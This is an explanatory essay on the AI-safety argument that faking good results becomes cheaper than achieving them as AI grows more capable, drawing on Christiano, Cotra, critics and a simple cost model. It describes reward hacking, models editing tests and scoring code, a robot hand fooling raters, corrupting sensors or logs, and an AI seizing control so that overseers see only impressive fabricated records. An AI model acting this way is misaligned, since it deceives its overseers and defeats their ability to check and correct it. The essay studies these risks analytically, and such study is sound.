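# The argument that faking good outcomes gets cheaper than producing them as AI becomes more capable

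## What does it mean to fake a good outcome instead of producing it?

People mostly judge an AI system by its results, which they learn about indirectly through test scores, sensor readings, official statistics and users' opinions. A system can therefore get a good verdict by doing the job well, by corrupting the figures, or by misleading its judges into thinking the job went well. Some researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, argue that the balance among these options shifts as AI becomes able to reason, plan and act better and at lower cost. Better reasoning makes false figures and false beliefs much easier to create. Real improvement gets easier more slowly, because concrete still has to set and patients still have to finish drug trials. If these researchers are right, good results from a very capable system deserve less trust than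 the same results from a weak one.

### Three routes to a good verdict

Suppose a city puts an AI system in charge of cutting crime. (The example is based on *What failure looks like*, an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, which contrasts preventing crime with reducing reported crime.) Once a year, the city council judges the system by the number of crimes in police records and residents' ratings of their own safety.

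The outcome is the state of the world that people care about, in this case how much crime there is. The police count is a measurement that stands in for the outcome. The council is the evaluator because it judges how good the outcome was. The residents who fill in the survey are also evaluators, to a lesser extent.

Producing a good outcome means getting the good verdict by making the outcome good. The system works out where assaults cluster, the city repairs the street lights and moves patrols there, and fewer people get hurt. The count falls and the ratings rise because the streets are safer.

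Tampering means corrupting the measurement. A system that can edit the records database could relabel assaults as disturbances, while one without that access might redesign the crime reporting line so that half the callers give up. Human police forces offer precedents. Laurel Eckhouse studied how American police respond to being managed by numbers. She looked for manipulation in rape statistics because departments can reclassify a rape as "unfounded", concluding that it never happened, and cannot do this with other violent crimes. Wrong figures are not always faked, though. Fields (2026) reported in *Washington crime stats system experienced a 'systemic breakdown' of internal controls* that federal prosecutors had found a significant number of Washington police reports with classifications that made crime look lower than it was. The city's inspector general reviewed data from 2015 to 2025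 and found a long breakdown of internal controls but no indication of fraud.

Persuasion changes what the evaluator believes without altering the records. The system could send residents a stream of reassuring local news, or brief the council using whichever comparison year makes the system's results look best. This counts as faking only when the resulting belief is false. If burglaries have halved and nobody has noticed, telling people so is honest, and arguably part of the job. *Beyond Crime Stats* (Harvard Kennedy School Government Performance Lab, 2025) reports that crime statistics reveal little about whether residents feel safe. A city that wants its residents to be less afraid therefore has good reason to survey them, but the survey would also reward the system for giving them a false sense of security.

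Faking covers tampering and deceptive persuasion. The two often go together, as when a system falsifies a figure and then bases a speech on it.

### Rewards, proxies and human feedback

The council rewards the system for a lower police count, rather than for less crime, because nobody observes crime directly. Police heard about almost half of violent victimizations in the United States in 2024, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Key Findings from the 2024 NCVS*, a summary of the national survey of crime victims. The share was 73% for robbery, 40% for simple assault and 24% for rape and sexual assault. Reported crime is therefore a proxy, a measurable quantity that serves as a target in place of the outcome. It falls when there is less crime, but also when victims lose faith in the police and stop calling.

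Proxies matter so much in AI because of how developers train these systems. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number (the reward) that scores the result, and becomes more likely to repeat high-scoring actions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with a thermostat that gets a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. It starts by switching the heater on and off at random and, after many trials, learns to heat the room when it is cold. In a real device the reward would have to come from a thermometer, and a device that could warm only the thermometer would collect the same reward in a freezing room.

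Most of what people want from AI, such as a helpful answer or a graceful movement, can't be measured with an instrument or a formula. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) described a way around this problem, developed with DeepMind. A simulated robot began by moving at random, and a person periodically watched two short clips and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. The algorithm looked for the reward function that best explained the person's choices and trained the robot on it. It then showed the person more clips, choosing those it was least certain about. The robot learned to backflip from about 900 choices, which took less than an hour of the person's time. The researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, but it produced a less elegant flip. The technical paper, *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), explains that a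 human overseer's preferences replace the reward the environment would otherwise supply.

Chatbots learn in much the same way. In the standard recipe for human-feedback training, as Lambert describes it, developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's comparisons between answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the first model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The raters' opinions are a proxy for real quality, and the reward model is a proxy for those opinions. Developers now also train models on rewards that a program can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right, which replaces the raters with a measurement.

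The 2017 work already included a faked outcome. OpenAI had trained a robot hand to grasp objects, with people judging from video. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from that angle. Nobody had altered the camera or the records. The evaluators came to believe something false and rewarded it, which is persuasion in the terms used here. This took no cunning, because training strengthened whichever movement the raters approved of, and hovering was easier to stumble on than gripping. The researchers fixed the problem by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth. According to a post on the later paper *When Your AIs Deceive You*, human-feedback training can generally encourage bad behavior where it can look better to evaluators than it is.

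### Reward hacking

Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the task's designers did not intend. The formal definitions also require the true result to be bad. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) briefly describes it as an agent doing well by the proxy reward and poorly by the true one. Optimizing for a proxy can improve real results for a while before it makes them worse. Lambert describes training runs in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the real quality of the answers peaks and then declines.

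A designer can almost never choose a proxy that is impossible to hack. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if raising the expected score on it can never lower the expected true reward. They proved that when an agent may behave in any way, two reward functions that rank behaviors differently can meet this condition only if one of them is constant. A constant reward gives every behavior the same score, so an agent can't learn anything from it. The proof shows only that hacking is possible. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* points out that knowing a proxy is hackable does not settle whether the trained system will behave well.

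Reward hacking is also broader than faking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes self-driving cars in a traffic simulation that were trained to maximize average speed and learned to block the on-ramps. Highway traffic flowed freely while the cars on the ramps stood still, and the average went up. The speed figure was accurate, but it was a bad target, and by the true reward the result was worse than ordinary human driving. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) calls this reward gaming, where the agent exploits a flaw in how the designers specified the reward. It distinguishes this from reward tampering, where the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) makes the same distinction and divides tampering into two kinds. An agent may alter the reward function itself, for instance by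 editing its code, or it may corrupt the information that the function receives. In the city, changing the formula for the crime index would alter the function, and relabeling assaults would corrupt its input. Chasing burglars into the next town would be gaming, because the city's figures would still be correct.

Tampering of this sort already happens on a small scale. In late 2025, NIST, the US government's standards institute, collected cases from groups that evaluate AI models. METR found that models raised their scores on software tasks by modifying the tests or the scoring code. Scale AI found models searching the web for benchmark answers. Blocking the models' access to a site that hosted many of the benchmarks lowered their performance by about 15%.

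The same pattern could occur on bigger jobs. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) gives two hypothetical examples. A system rewarded for novel scientific findings might falsify its data, and one rewarded for popular software might bias the user feedback.

### What "cheap" covers

"Cheaper" here refers to more than money. Whether a system fakes a good outcome or produces it, getting a good verdict takes time, and it takes computation because the system has to work out what to do. It may also take materials and labor, such as lamps, patrol cars and people to drive them. Faking has the added cost of possible punishment, which honest work mostly avoids. We can estimate that cost by multiplying the chance of getting caught by what the faker would then lose.

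Relabeling ten thousand assaults takes almost no materials and, for software, very little time. The main difficulty is getting past the auditor. The difficulty also depends on which systems, data, tools and people an AI system can reach. Relabeling is trivial for a system with editing rights, but one without them may have to break in. In Washington, as Fields reported, the police had dissolved an independent unit that reviewed their statistics in 2013, and the inspector general linked its loss to uncorrected errors. By mid-2026 the department had put 13 officers on leave during an internal inquiry, though investigators had found no grounds for charging anyone. It is less obvious what an AI system has to lose. Its developers can lower its reward, retrain it or withdraw it from use, but whether any of that deters it depends on how it came to act as it does.

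Raising the cost of faking does not always reduce it, either. *Juking the Stats* (Gibilisco and Horz, 2026) presents a game-theoretic model in which an enforcer chooses both how hard to fight crime and how to report it. Under some conditions, raising the cost of manipulating the data leads to more misreporting. The model is about human police who care what others infer about them from their numbers, so the result may not carry over to software.

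### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who say that faking is cheap for AI may mean any of the following.

1. On some task today, faking costs less than producing.
2. As capability rises, the cost of faking falls relative to the cost of producing.
3. At high capability, faking costs less than producing on most of the tasks that matter.

Faking a good outcome is already easier than producing one on some tasks, as it was for the robot hand in 2017. Altering a crime report has been easier than catching a burglar for as long as police have kept records, and cities have lived with that by paying people to check. These examples do little to show that faking becomes easier relative to producing the outcome as AI becomes more capable. If the relative difficulty never changed, more capable AI would bring more of an old problem.

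The argument holds only if faking a good outcome becomes cheaper relative to producing it. Both costs can fall, as long as the cost of faking falls faster. But faking must also become the cheaper option on most of the important tasks. Suppose that with good auditors a convincing fake costs ten times as much as honest crime prevention, and that a better AI system brings this down to three times. The relative cost of faking has dropped a long way, but actually preventing crime is still cheaper. The range of tasks matters too, because the situation would be a good deal less worrying if AI could cheaply fake a student essay but not a working bridge.

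One model caught editing its own tests supports the claim that faking a good outcome can be easier than producing one today. To support the claim that faking becomes easier relative to producing as AI becomes more capable, a researcher would have to compare weaker and stronger systems on the same task and estimate how much effort each would need to fake a good outcome and to produce one. Such comparisons are much rarer than anecdotes.

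### Cost and inclination

Even if all these claims are true, an AI system may not fake anything. An accountant knows how to falsify an invoice but may never do it. Likewise, the city's system might have editing rights, no auditor and a council that believes everything it reports, and still fix the street lights. How much effort a fake takes is a separate question from whether a given system is inclined to use it. NIST similarly treats models' willingness to violate the spirit of an instruction as a separate issue from whether a test has loopholes.

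Everitt and colleagues make the distinction precise for idealized agents. In their framework, an agent has an instrumental goal (one it holds as a means to something else) of causing an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase the reward it observes. An agent that can influence its reward process meets only the first of these conditions. They also describe designs for which tampering is not an instrumental goal, however capable the agent becomes. In one family of designs, the agent judges future plans by its current reward function, so it gains nothing by rewriting that function, even if doing so takes no effort. These are theorems about formal models, and it is an open question how far systems built from large language models resemble them.

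In practice, a system's inclination to fake depends partly on how easy faking is, because training connects the two. Trial and error reinforces whatever the system tries that scores well, and the system will tend to try an easy fake before a difficult success. A system that starts with no leaning towards deception can pick one up this way, as the robot hand did, if fakes are easy during training and nobody catches them. If developers block the easy fakes during training, the system may avoid them later, even when they are easy again.

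## Where does the argument come from and what exactly does it claim?

The argument comes mainly from two researchers in alignment, the part of AI safety that tries to get AI systems to pursue what people want. Paul Christiano set out one version in March 2018 and a broader one in March 2019. Ajeya Cotra added a third in her essay *Without specific countermeasures* (2022), where she named Christiano as the strongest influence on her views. AI systems fake good outcomes in all three versions, but for different reasons. Only the 2019 version includes the explicit claim that AI reduces the difficulty of reaching one kind of goal faster than it does for another.

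### A machine that sees the world through sensors

Christiano wants AI that serves human interests and can still compete with AI from developers who neglect them. To see what safe AI would have to compete with, he described a powerful design that somebody might plausibly build and worked out how it could go wrong. He later told the researcher Carl Shulman, in the comments on *What failure looks like*, that he did not mean it as a forecast.

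The design has three parts, which developers train together. The first is a model that predicts what the system's sensors will show after it acts. The second is a reward model like those used to train chatbots, which learns from people's scores for sequences of actions and the predicted sensor readings. The third chooses actions and works roughly like AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go. It searches ahead through possible sequences of actions, predicts what the sensors would show for each, and picks the one with the highest predicted score. Training also teaches the system to guess the results of its own searches, so later searches start from better guesses.

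The people in this loop score actions and sensor readings, not the outcome itself. In principle they could mark down a sequence in which the system visibly tampers with a camera, but Christiano expected this check to fail as the system improved. The reasons for its individual actions would become too complicated to follow, and people would have to judge the actions by whether their consequences looked good.

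Christiano considered two ways humans might judge a predicted future and thought neither would work. They could check that humans remain in control and can correct the system later. But they would see only whether humans appear to be in control, and if that appearance differs even slightly from actual control, the system does best by keeping actual control and leaving humans the appearance. Alternatively, they could judge directly whether the predicted future is good, but that would require preferences about an entire world, under conditions nobody has faced yet.

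Christiano used this setting in a short passage headed "Maintaining a fiction". The system's goal is to make the sensors show good things, and it can do so by improving the world or by controlling what reaches the sensors. The world is subject to many more constraints than a sensor feed, so Christiano concluded that controlling the feed would yield "much more desirable-looking outcomes, much more easily".

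The first half of that conclusion is close to a theorem. Suppose a hospital judges an AI system by cameras in its wards. A system that leaves the cameras alone can show only pictures of wards it is able to bring about. A system that controls the feed can show all of those pictures and many more, including pictures of healthy patients whom no doctor could have saved. Write R for the score, o for a sensor reading, and o(w) for the reading that a real state of the world w would give. Then

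max R(o) over all possible readings ≥ max R(o(w)) over the states w that the system can bring about.

The best picture in the larger set must score at least as well as the best one in the smaller set, however capable the system is.

The words "much more easily" need a separate argument, because the inequality covers how good a fake can look, not how hard it is to produce. The system would have to act in the world to seize a camera feed, and some feeds are well guarded. Christiano did not estimate how hard this would be, but he thought people would struggle to notice the attempt. Even a system of human ability could work with an outside attacker who corrupts the sensor, or copy itself to another server and organize the attack from there. And because the design searches for whatever scores highest, its developers would be directing the search toward attacks that nobody catches.

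He also saw that developers could make the sensors harder to corrupt. But he worried that if they kept raising the difficulty, they might eventually have a system that could control its observations only by physically overpowering the developers. On this view, good security makes faking harder, but the ways of faking that remain are catastrophic.

### Goals that trial and error can reach

A year later, in *What failure looks like*, Christiano went from discussing one machine to discussing a society that depends on many. Part I, "You get what you measure", is the relevant half; Part II is about AI systems that seek influence for themselves. He noted that none of the essay's concerns were new.

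Part I starts with a voter called Bob. Somebody who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, or build a model that predicts Bob's behavior and use it to search for something that will influence him. Neither method requires understanding why a message works. Helping Bob figure out whether he *should* vote for Alice does require understanding the question, because the helper can't make a thousand attempts and keep the best. It may not be clear for years, if ever, whether electing her would lead to the society he wants.

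Christiano gives four other pairs of this kind besides the one about reported and actual crime. It is easier to measure whether you have persuaded someone than whether you have helped them find the truth. It is also easier to measure whether people feel less uncertain than whether they know more, whether they report being more satisfied with life than whether you have helped them live well, and whether they have more wealth on paper than whether they have more real control over resources.

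Trial and error needs a quick, easily obtained signal of success, and only one goal in each pair provides one. That goal is already easier to pursue. Christiano writes that machine learning "will widen the gap". It lets people try vastly more strategies, which helps much more when there is a signal of success.

Tobias Baumann asked in the comments why AI should make this worse, since human organizations already pursue what they can measure and a generally intelligent system should be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure. Christiano answered that machine learning largely consists of techniques that try many things and do more of what works. But he agreed that an advantage at easily measured goals is "not a general or necessary feature of AI". The gap widens because of how developers currently train AI, and a system that became more capable in some other way might not widen it.

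The gap between easy and hard goals differs slightly from the gap between faking good outcomes and producing them. A system that keeps getting better at lowering reported crime might do it honestly, by preventing crime. Christiano's argument therefore also requires that the easiest remaining ways to improve such a number be dishonest. He predicts this but does not derive it.

He predicts that corporations will deliver value as measured by profit, and that this will eventually mean mostly manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. Investors who want to use their profits to have an impact will have advisers who manipulate them into thinking they have had one. Police forces will reduce complaints and make people feel safer, eventually by hiding their own failures, suppressing complaints and coercing citizens. Legislators will pass laws that seem to address real problems,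 while the public becomes less able to perceive those problems and hears increasingly convincing stories about where the world is heading.

Only some of this is faking. Extortion brings in real profit, so the accounts are accurate, and the problem is that profit was the wrong target. The investors' advisers rely entirely on deceptive persuasion, and the legislators come close to it. The police use a mixture. Suppressing complaints corrupts the measurement and creating a false sense of security misleads the evaluators, but coercion does neither. *What failure looks like* is therefore an argument about proxies in general, which includes the argument about faking.

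Christiano expected people to cope for a while by recognizing the problems, improving the proxies and restricting the worst behavior, and many of them really would get richer. Eventually the system would become too complex for unaided human reasoning to correct. People would then have to automate the corrections too, by trial and error against some measurable target, and the corrections would have the same problem. There might never be a moment when everybody agreed that things had gone wrong.

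Christiano doesn't estimate how much effort it takes to produce a misleading story or a good law, how fast that effort falls for either, or when one starts to take less effort than the other. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah nominated the essay for a review of the forum's best posts of 2019, but called it "light on concrete details".

### Playing the training game

Cotra imagines a company, Magma, that trains a model, Alex. She makes three assumptions. The first is that Magma races to train the most powerful model it can, even one that could defeat humanity if so inclined. The second is that training on a wide variety of tasks with human feedback and automatic scores is enough to produce a model that can do frontier science by itself. The third is that Magma's safety work is naive. The company makes sure that Alex behaves well in everyday situations, but takes only the most basic and obvious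 precautions against a takeover. Cotra says she makes the first and third assumptions as a starting point, to see what would happen without stronger measures, and not because she believes them.

Alex works at a computer, seeing the screen and typing. It first learns to predict what comes next in large amounts of data, then to imitate people, and finally to earn rewards. It might earn them for efficient code, answers that its evaluators believe are truthful, or business advice that works when followed. A model that can do machine learning research will also understand its own position. Cotra compares such a model to an English major who knows exactly how a professor's politics affect grades.

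Such a model would do best by "playing the training game", which means making its behavior look as good as possible to Magma's researchers and knowingly disregarding what they wanted whenever that earned more reward. Cotra thinks such opportunities would be common, because evaluators are wrong about some things. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s and Alex had discovered that the Earth goes around the Sun, it would have scored better by keeping quiet. Subtler cases include flattery, or making Magma's supply chain more efficient from day to day but less able to withstand a rare, very costly shortage.

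Better evaluators change the problem but don't remove it. The *Appendices* to the essay describe a series of checks in which sixth graders check Alex's honesty towards third graders, ninth graders check its honesty towards sixth graders, and so on. Alex might learn that someone better informed is always checking. But the final checkers are the most careful people Magma can afford, and Alex could behave as though they were always the ones judging, while exploiting the mistakes that even they make. Complete honesty could at best do as well as this strategy, and only if training contained no situation in which Alex could see that a lie would benefit it.

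This compares the rewards for honesty and lying. An honest Alex gives up reward whenever a lie would have scored higher, and the amount of work the lie takes hardly matters.

In the *Appendices*, Cotra considers how difficult and risky outright tampering would be. Alex might edit the logs of its actions before evaluators read them, alter the website where they enter scores, or bribe an employee. She regards this as more speculative than playing on people's biases. Discovery could lead to a large penalty or a retraining project, opportunities may be rare, and Alex may consistently find it easier to earn reward in normal ways, which would still involve a lot of manipulation. So tampering and persuasion may differ greatly in difficulty and risk. She also thinks that requiring Alex to justify its claims would work well in areas like mathematics and physics, where proofs and demonstrations are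 unusually easy and decisive. In policy, economics and parts of biology, the evidence leaves much more room for a misleading case. If that is right, the argument about faking is weakest for theorems and strongest for subjects like economic policy.

The story changes when Magma deploys perhaps hundreds of thousands or millions of copies of Alex to do research. The copies speed up science enormously, including the science of making more and better copies. Magma's researchers are soon like someone from 1700 watching a sped-up film of everything that happened up to 2022. They can no longer judge individual decisions, such as how many widgets a factory in Tulsa should make this year, so they rely on crude signals, like whether profits are rising and whether people seem better off. Alex can still earn reward by delivering real profits and discoveries, but it can now also arrange events or change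 records so that results merely look good, coerce the people who assign the rewards, or edit the rewards directly.

Cotra argues that Alex ultimately does best by taking control. What it does next depends on what training has led it to care about. If it cares about people believing that it does a good job, it could control everything they see of its work. Researchers who asked for logs or bug reports would then receive impressive-looking records unrelated to what was happening in the datacenter.

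Before this, though, Alex has produced decades' worth of real innovation in months. Good outcomes have become much easier to achieve, but Alex still fakes them, since honest work can't get the maximum reward every time. Evaluators make mistakes, and training only works if better results get more reward than worse ones. Cotra's argument therefore doesn't depend on real improvement being slow or difficult.

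### The premises, and who asserts them

Put together, the three versions suggest an argument with six premises.

1. People judge an AI system by measurements and impressions, because they can't observe the outcome directly. Christiano says this in both of his versions, and Cotra agrees.
2. A fake can earn a verdict at least as good as the best one available honestly. Christiano argued for this in 2018 from the lack of constraints on sensors. Cotra argues for it from the mistakes that evaluators make. The 2019 essay takes it for granted.
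3. As AI systems do more complicated work, people lose the ability to tell a fake from the real thing. All three versions assert this.
4. As capability rises, the cost of faking falls faster than the cost of producing. Christiano's 2019 essay comes closest, with its claim about goals that are easy and hard to measure. In 2018 he said that faking was much easier and that more powerful searches would make it harder to catch, without comparing how fast the two costs fall. Cotra does not assert it.
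5. Producing stays expensive because real improvement has to wait for physical processes that better thinking cannot remove. Nobody here argues for this. Christiano's 2018 remark about the constraints on the world hints at it, his 2019 essay explains the gap by a lack of feedback instead, and Cotra's story points the other way.
6. Training, or competition between organizations, favors whatever earns the best verdict most easily. Christiano locates this pressure in the machine's search in 2018 and in trial and error across society in 2019. Cotra locates it in the rewards.

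The conclusion is that as AI systems become more capable, more of the good outcomes they report will be fake. The premises don't establish whether faking a good outcome will become easier than producing one on most important tasks.

The argument's main sources barely use the physical premise, which is surprising because it is the most intuitive reason to expect faking to win. Showing that AI makes real improvement much cheaper would weaken premises 4 and 5, which are about costs, but would leave Cotra's version mostly intact. Her version depends on the other four premises, so evidence that people can keep catching fakes would weaken it much more.

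### Objections to the widening gap

The economist Robin Hanson argued against the idea of a widening gap in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*. Economists have long studied what happens when an agent, such as a manager, acts for a principal, such as an owner, who can't see everything the agent does. The agent usually gets something extra, and some of the potential value is lost. Hanson finds it plausible that such losses grow roughly in proportion to the activity. The same could hold as AI systems become more capable, in which case people would lose more in total but gain enough to come out ahead.

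If Hanson is right, premise 4 has little support, because faking would take a constant share of a growing total. He added that economists' models of a perfectly rational agent working for a principal of limited rationality don't show huge extra losses. One reader objected that this literature tends to assume institutions strong enough to detect and deter a very powerful agent's misbehavior, which is what's in doubt. Christiano thought AI would probably still raise people's absolute wealth, but he worried about their share of influence over the future. I think Hanson's proportional rule is a sensible default for human agents, but it isn't a measurement, and neither side offered data on AI.

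The forum author Grue_Slinky raised three other doubts in *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, written at the end of the 2010s. The first, based on history, is that people given a powerful new optimizer tend to find out quickly where it doesn't work and stop using it there. In the late 1940s, the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, a practical method for finding the best solution to a large class of problems. He later used it to plan his own diet, and the result included 500 gallons of vinegar. He took vinegar off the list of foods, and the next diet included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more rounds, he gave up on planning his diet this way and ate sensibly.

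The vinegar is an easy case because anyone can see that 500 gallons of it isn't a meal, whereas a fake good outcome gets its high score by passing inspection. Another reader pointed out that Dantzig could ignore the algorithm's advice, while the systems in Christiano's story act with some autonomy and could do unexpected things before people notice. Christiano's answer to Baumann also applies here. He expected trouble from methods that try huge numbers of strategies and keep whatever scores well, on a scale that no earlier tool allowed.

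Grue_Slinky's second doubt was that plenty of machine learning was already in use with no sign of the predicted problem. This no longer holds as a claim about faking in general. In 2025 NIST collected clear examples of models editing their own tests, although these can't show whether the gap is widening. A reader at the time replied that the scenario applies only once AI is responsible for a very large part of the economy, perhaps more than 90%. If so, a lack of early signs doesn't count against the prediction, but the prediction is also hard to test beforehand.

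The third doubt is why dependence on what is easy to measure should be the weakness that matters. Deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks, also needed huge datasets and struggled with cause and effect, and one could write an alarming story about either limit. One reply was that deep learning would probably overcome those limits, while getting it to do what people mean instead of what they measure seemed the most likely to stay difficult. That is a forecast about research, and Christiano's reply to Baumann leaves room for it to be wrong.

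### Ngo's dilemma

The AI researcher Richard Ngo wrote a longer critique of Part I, and complained that such an exceptional claim rested on little more than half a blog post. His central objection was that the ability needed to fake good outcomes well would also make honest work on hard-to-measure goals possible. To hide rising crime for years, a police system would have to deal with surveys, studies and people actively trying to expose it. Ngo doubted that a narrow system trained on one easily measured statistic could manage this, and questioned how it would learn in training that a scheme was going to unravel months later. A system with the general reasoning to succeed could also learn from a few examples and follow vague instructions, as people do, so developers would find it easier to point it at the real goal.

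Ngo also doubted that the pressure to use such systems would be strong. Voters pay little attention to most laws, the largest technology companies have enormous cash reserves, and governments regulate finance and health care heavily to prevent much smaller harms. An automated economy might be easier to understand than the present one, because planners could track many more quantities.

Christiano replied that he had never meant to limit Part I to narrow systems, and Ngo added a note to his critique saying that he no longer fully endorsed that section. The scope of the scenario has confused other readers too. Christiano later described the catastrophic versions of "you get what you measure" as a kind of power-seeking by misaligned AI, in a clarification that a reader quotes under *What failure looks like*. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* considers a similar threat without power-seeking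 and finds it interesting and perhaps plausible, but not convincing.

On the dilemma, Christiano accepted that a capable system understands what it is doing, but its developers still work by trial and error. They can't see what a system is aiming at, so they can choose between systems only by results they are able to check. A system may understand what would help Bob decide how to vote even though the process that produced it rewarded it for convincing him. Christiano agreed that AI would bring great benefits. He predicted that easily measured goals would become easier to pursue than others, so the organizations pursuing them would do better, but he did not predict fiercer competition.

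This narrowed the dispute to how training carries over to new situations. Ngo distinguished measurements that are practical to use in training from those that are practical only for checking a system already in use. Whole academic disciplines might study a powerful system's effects for years, far more attention than any single training example could get. A system that had never trained against those studies would have had no practice at fooling them. Ngo thought it would probably have learned to follow instructions, since it would have been bad at deceiving anybody for most of its training.

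Christiano expected the two kinds of measurement to be much closer together. Developers will look for training methods that produce systems that do well on the more demanding checks, and he thought it realistic to train on 10,000 past examples of plans that took a year. But a system that does well on the one-year check may still do badly by the standard people care about. For example, developers might train a system on people's verdicts after a week and check it on their verdicts after a year, when what matters is how things stand after a century. Christiano saw a significant chance that such a system would pass the one-year check and then go wrong. He also thought it was a wide-open question how training generalizes. When arguing with pessimists, he put the chance of a benign result, if people really tried, at no less than 25% or 50%, and when arguing with optimists, he put it at no more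 than 50% or 75%.

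## Under what conditions does faking become the cheaper choice?

Christiano and his critics argued over whether a gap would widen, but none of them specified what makes up the cost of faking good outcomes or the cost of producing them. A simple formula for each cost makes it easier to see when faking would be cheaper. The numbers here are invented, so they illustrate the argument but aren't evidence for it.

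### Two cost formulas

Take a single task with a single verdict at stake. Producing a good outcome has a thinking cost, which falls as capability rises, and a physical cost, such as building, growing or waiting, which better thinking alone doesn't remove. Write k for capability and let an ordinary system have k = 1. A system with k = 10 does the same thinking for a tenth of the cost. If B is the physical cost and C is the thinking cost at k = 1, then

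cost of producing = B + C/k.

Faking takes thought as well. The faker has to find the hole in the audit and make up figures that agree with one another. Call the thinking cost of a convincing fake D, again at k = 1. The faker also runs a detection risk, which is the chance q of getting caught multiplied by the loss L that follows:

cost of faking = D/k + qL.

Suppose that B = 40, C = 60, D = 400, q = 0.5 and L = 50. For the ordinary system, an honest job costs 100 and a fake costs 425. Almost all of the fake's cost is thinking, so it falls much faster than the honest job's cost as k rises. The table also shows the cost of an honest job when the physical cost is halved.

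| Capability (k) | Producing, B = 40 | Producing, B = 20 | Faking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 80 | 425 |
| 10 | 46 | 26 | 65 |
| 20 | 43 | 23 | 45 |
| 50 | 41.2 | 21.2 | 33 |
| 100 | 40.6 | 20.6 | 29 |
| Without limit | 40 | 20 | 25 |

The costs are equal when (D − C)/k = B − qL, so faking is cheaper once k passes (D − C)/(B − qL), which is 340/15, or about 22.7. A developer who tested this system at k = 5, 10 and 20 would see honest work every time because it was cheaper, so those results would be little evidence of what happens at k = 30.

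### When the crossover never comes

If a convincing fake takes more thought than the real thing (D is greater than C), the left side of that equation is always positive. The right side must be positive too, which requires the physical cost (B) to exceed the detection risk (qL). Otherwise, faking never becomes cheaper, however capable the system is. This is always true of a task with no physical cost, because the detection risk can't be less than zero. Proving a theorem comes close to being such a task.

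Halving B from 40 to 20 makes it smaller than the detection risk of 25, so faking never becomes the cheaper option. The cost of faking relative to producing still falls throughout, from more than five times as much to 1.25 times.

The cost of faking relative to honest work falls as k rises only if D/C is greater than qL/B. With no physical cost and the other numbers unchanged, a fake costs about seven times as much as honest work at k = 1 and about 48 times as much at k = 100. The ratio rises because thinking gets cheaper for both, while the punishment for faking stays the same.

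Some fakes take less thought than the real thing, as when OpenAI's robot hand hovered in front of the camera instead of gripping the object. If the risk of detection also counts for less than the physical work of the real task, systems have a reason to fake at every level of capability. If it counts for more, only the weaker systems do. Suppose a student of ability k needs 60/k units of effort to write an essay and 10/k to copy one, and the risk of being caught counts as another 25 units. At k = 1, the student does better by copying, which totals 35 units against 60 for writing. At k = 4, writing takes 15 units and copying totals 27.5, so the stronger student does better by writing the essay.

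The argument about AI therefore requires both that good fakes are hard enough to make that today's systems mostly do honest work, and that the physical demands of real improvement outweigh the risk of detection. Without the second condition, systems in this model never switch from honest work to faking as they become more capable.

### What the formulas leave out

B, q and L are constants here, but all three may change with capability. A better planner might need fewer trial buildings or shorter drug trials, which would lower B. A better faker might be harder to catch, which would lower q, but inspectors can use better AI too. Small changes in these values can move the crossover or remove it. When B is 20, the crossover returns if q falls below 0.4, and at q = 0.2 it occurs at k = 34. In the original case, raising L from 50 to 80 removes the crossover.

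The formulas also assume that a fake and a real success earn the same verdict. But a fake may look better than any real result, as with Christiano's hospital cameras. If the fake's verdict is worth more, the difference can be subtracted from the cost of faking. With B = 20, a fake whose verdict was worth 10 more than the honest one would be the better choice above k = 68. With no physical cost, a bonus of more than 25 would make faking the better choice at some level of capability. Cotra's version of the argument relies on such a bonus, which comes from evaluators' mistakes.

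Fakes can also have physical costs, for instance if a system has to stage a scene for inspectors who visit in person. Adding these costs to the detection risk would make faking the cheaper choice less often. The formulas also describe a system that compares costs and picks the lowest. Trial-and-error training pushes systems toward this behavior, but it can only reinforce fakes that the system has tried.

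### Economists on rewarding the wrong work

Economists have written a lot about how people respond when an employer pays for measured results. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) wanted to explain why so many jobs pay a fixed wage even when good measures of output exist. Most earlier models gave the worker a single task. In theirs, the worker divides attention among several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others.

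One of Holmstrom and Milgrom's examples is paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but opponents expected them to give up on curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, and to drill the basic skills the tests covered. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that a fixed wage can be better than any bonus, as the opponents argued.

Their clearest case is a contractor remodeling a house. The homeowner can measure whether the job finishes on time but can't measure attention to detail, and a job done with no attention to detail is worth nothing. The contractor is happy to work up to a certain number of hours and doesn't mind how to divide them. On a fixed wage, the contractor will divide them as the homeowner asks. With any bonus for finishing on time, however small, an hour spent on speed pays more than an hour spent on detail, so the contractor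 spends every hour on speed and the job is worthless. The best contract of the type they study therefore has no bonus.

That result assumes that an hour on one task replaces an hour on the other. If teaching children to reason also made it easier to teach them basic skills, a bonus for test scores would do less harm, and the best bonus would be larger.

The contractor finishes the job on time and the students learn the basics, so the contractor and most of the teachers are not faking anything. But a footnote mentions a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving her geography classes the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating. Another footnote treats manipulation as wasteful, so the employer should choose a bonus that balances the waste against the real work the bonus encourages.

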